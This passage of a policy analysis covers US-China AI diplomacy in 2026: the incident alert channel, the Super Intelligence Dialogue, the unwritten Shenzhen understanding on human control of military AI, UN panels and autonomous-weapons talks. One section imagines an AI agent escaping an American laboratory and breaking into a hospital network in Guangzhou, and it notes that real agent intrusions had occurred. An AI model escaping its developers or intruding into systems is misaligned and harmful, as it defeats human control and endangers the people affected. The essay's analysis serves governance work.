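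On 20 September, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). They did not discuss American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Leaving out the controls made it easier to agree on alerts but left unaddressed the American policy that Beijing resents most.

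At the White House, Xi said China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails.

Each government then published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's version, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

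| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
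| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The two versions are so close that officials must have negotiated the wording together. The largest difference is that the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, although the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". This could cause confusion if "super intelligence" ever appeared in a joint legal text, but so far it matters little.

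Neither version mentions human control, testing or any limit on what developers may build. Xi raised human control in person that week, so its absence suggests that the Americans did not want it, the Chinese did not press for it, or nobody had time to negotiate it. AI is seventh of the eight items in the Chinese list.

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, set limits on the dialogue almost at once, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The outcome fits well with what Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) had argued a week before the summit in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, that neither country was ready to slow down but that they still had plenty to discuss.

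### Has the dialogue met?

China and the United States have held the dialogue once, if the Manhattan talks count. China's commerce ministry called those talks the first dialogue on AI and said the two sides held them under their existing mechanism for trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That would explain why both governments announced a "next" exchange rather than a first one.

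It is less clear what happened to the November session. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the department responsible, according to Beijing Daily's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The leaders did discuss AI there, and either government could count that as the promised exchange. Neither seems to have announced a separate session by early December.

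Because the AI talks run through the trade mechanism, a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt them. Thorbecke had argued beforehand that they should be kept apart from the economic contest, so that nobody could use catastrophic risks as bargaining chips. The argument for using the trade mechanism is that Bessent and He already meet regularly and can speak for their leaders, which specialists in AI safety usually can't.

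### What the incident channel would do

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into a hospital network in Guangzhou. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to American servers and suspect American intelligence. If the two governments had a working channel, an official in Washington could tell Beijing within the hour that the intruder is an escaped agent, describe how it behaves, and ask for help in shutting it down. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the dialogue is meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The case is plausible, because AI agents had already broken into other organisations' systems that summer.

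Both countries would benefit from warning each other about an escaped model even while they raced, so they could agree to do it without much trust. But a government that reports an escape admits that one of its leading companies has lost control of a model, and it may reveal what the model can do. It might therefore wait until the other side has noticed. The receiver also can't be sure that a warning is true, because a government caught spying could send one to blame an escaped agent.

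The channel would help against both problems only if the two governments settled the details in advance. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. In mid-November, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). So far the governments have agreed to set up the channel, and there is no public sign that anyone has used it.

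The most detailed agenda has come from the Chinese side. After the summit, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, interviewed people involved in the talks. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?") reported that time had been short in September and that the negotiators planned to discuss specific problems in November. It suggested that they first agree on what counts as a major risk and what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a country fails to report.

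This resembles the reporting duties in European and Californian law, except that governments would report to each other instead of companies reporting to an authority. The two countries would also have to agree on a definition of loss of control, which each has so far been free to leave vague. An unofficial account can raise an idea without committing the government to it, so the list is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

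A good channel would lower *x* by limiting the damage from escapes. In the game, however, if *x* fell from 1.1 to 0.9, joint restraint would no longer be stable, and each state's payoff could fall from 3 to 0.2. That is a poor argument against the channel now, because both countries are already racing. If they race anyway, cutting *x* from 0.9 to 0.7 raises each side's payoff from 0.2 to 0.6.

### Shenzhen and the agreement nobody wrote down

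Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump also said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

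The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on more, but he described this further agreement in two ways in the same interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Only the first version would prevent a ship's missile defence from firing at an incoming missile by itself, since shooting down one missile is hardly a major operation.

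"Involved" is also a weak word. An officer who approves a list of 200 targets in ten minutes is involved, even though the software has made most of the decisions.

Voice of America reported in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but not military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week after Bessent's interview, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

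The 2024 sentence covered less than the agreement Bessent described, but it was stronger because both governments published it in the same words. A military planner in Beijing cannot follow an instruction that exists only in an American television interview. Bessent may still have reported the conversation accurately. Leaders sometimes settle things privately that their officials write down later, and the two militaries had already agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish the agreement he described.

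### Each side's accusation

After Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026, a Chinese state newspaper dismissed the call as a "Cold War" tactic. The phrase reflects a suspicion that the United States wants everyone to stop now that it is ahead. According to Thorbecke's September column, Yuyuan Tantian had already warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

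American policy gives Beijing grounds for suspicion. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The United States had also just signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Asked about the agreement, Mao Ning objected to drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive circles in AI, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). A joint slowdown under these conditions would leave China with fewer good chips and less time to make its own.

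The charge is weak when applied to the September call, though. The call came from a company that the US government had recently forced to take two models offline, and the American president rejected it, even though the US stood to gain from any plot to hold China back. Chinese commentators also claim nearly the opposite, that Washington sought talks because it fears losing, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). The United States might have both motives if its lead is shrinking, but the two claims can't both be evidence that it is winning.

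The US government argues that rules would give China the lead. Bessent told CNBC that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. When *x* is below 2, this is a sound argument against the United States restraining itself alone, because a state that does so gets the worst payoff in the game. It is not an argument against an agreement that binds both countries and that both can check. Trump also opposes global rules, so his objection must be that China would cheat, that the United States would gain more from racing, or that no foreign body should have a say over American companies. Only inspection could address the first objection, and a higher estimate of the danger could address the second. Kratsios's remarks suggest that the third would remain whatever China offered.

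American officials also accuse Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones. In "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals..." (November 2026), Reuters cited an unnamed American official who said Washington sees this as the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Washington is right, the fear of handing over the lead is somewhat exaggerated, because an American slowdown would also slow the Chinese companies by leaving them fewer new outputs to learn from.

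The American and Chinese governments each fear being the only one to restrain its AI development, and each suspects the other of trying to bring that about. Even if it is wrong, this suspicion does harm by making each side less receptive to the other's warnings. A warning from an American laboratory becomes less persuasive in Beijing, and Xi's appeals for human control can sound in Washington like an attempt to slow the United States down while it is ahead.

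### The United Nations

The UN has tried to broaden international discussion of AI. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted one resolution on AI led by the United States and another led by China, and each country supported the other's. In August 2025 the Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The dialogue is a meeting of governments and other interested groups, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

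In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. But China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, and that China was also ready to talk to the United States (Xinhua).

In the game, a scientific panel could help by bringing the two governments' estimates of *x* closer together, but it cannot inspect a data centre or punish anybody. It may have the least influence on the government that most needs persuading, because that government doubts the danger and voted against the panel. The panel may matter more to countries without frontier developers, most of which have no testing institute of their own and had little part in choosing the writers of the International AI Safety Report.

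China has its own reasons to prefer the UN. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, and Beijing has many friends among the governments to which it offers cheap AI. Its support for rules there may still be sincere, but China risks little by giving it, because the Assembly can't oblige it to do anything.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

The UN's new panel and dialogue cover only civilian AI. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in a separate forum in Geneva, under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The forum works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and after 13 years of discussion it had produced no binding rules.

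On 21 November 2026, the day after Bessent's interview, the governments there agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. In 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross jointly called for a treaty by 2026.

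Governments may find it easier to agree on a text than on what it forbids. In a 2018 position paper for these talks, China listed five features of the weapons it had in mind: they are lethal, work without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five. A drone that hunts people by itself but has an off switch would not fit the description. Since 2012, American policy has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate.

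Both formulas would let either country build most of the weapons it wants. Both countries have strong reasons to build autonomous ones, because a drone that waits for a human decision may lose to one that doesn't, and may stop working when the enemy jams its radio link. These weapons are also harder to inspect than data centres. A drone that needs an operator's approval to fire can look identical to one that fires on its own, and a software update could remove the need for approval after the inspectors had left.

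Most of this concerns human command of weapons rather than AI escaping its developers. But China's third and fifth features are closer to what AI researchers mean by loss of control, since they describe a machine that nobody can stop and that changes in ways nobody foresaw. If the experts in Geneva banned weapons with those two features alone, the United States and China would share a legal rule against building one kind of uncontrollable AI.
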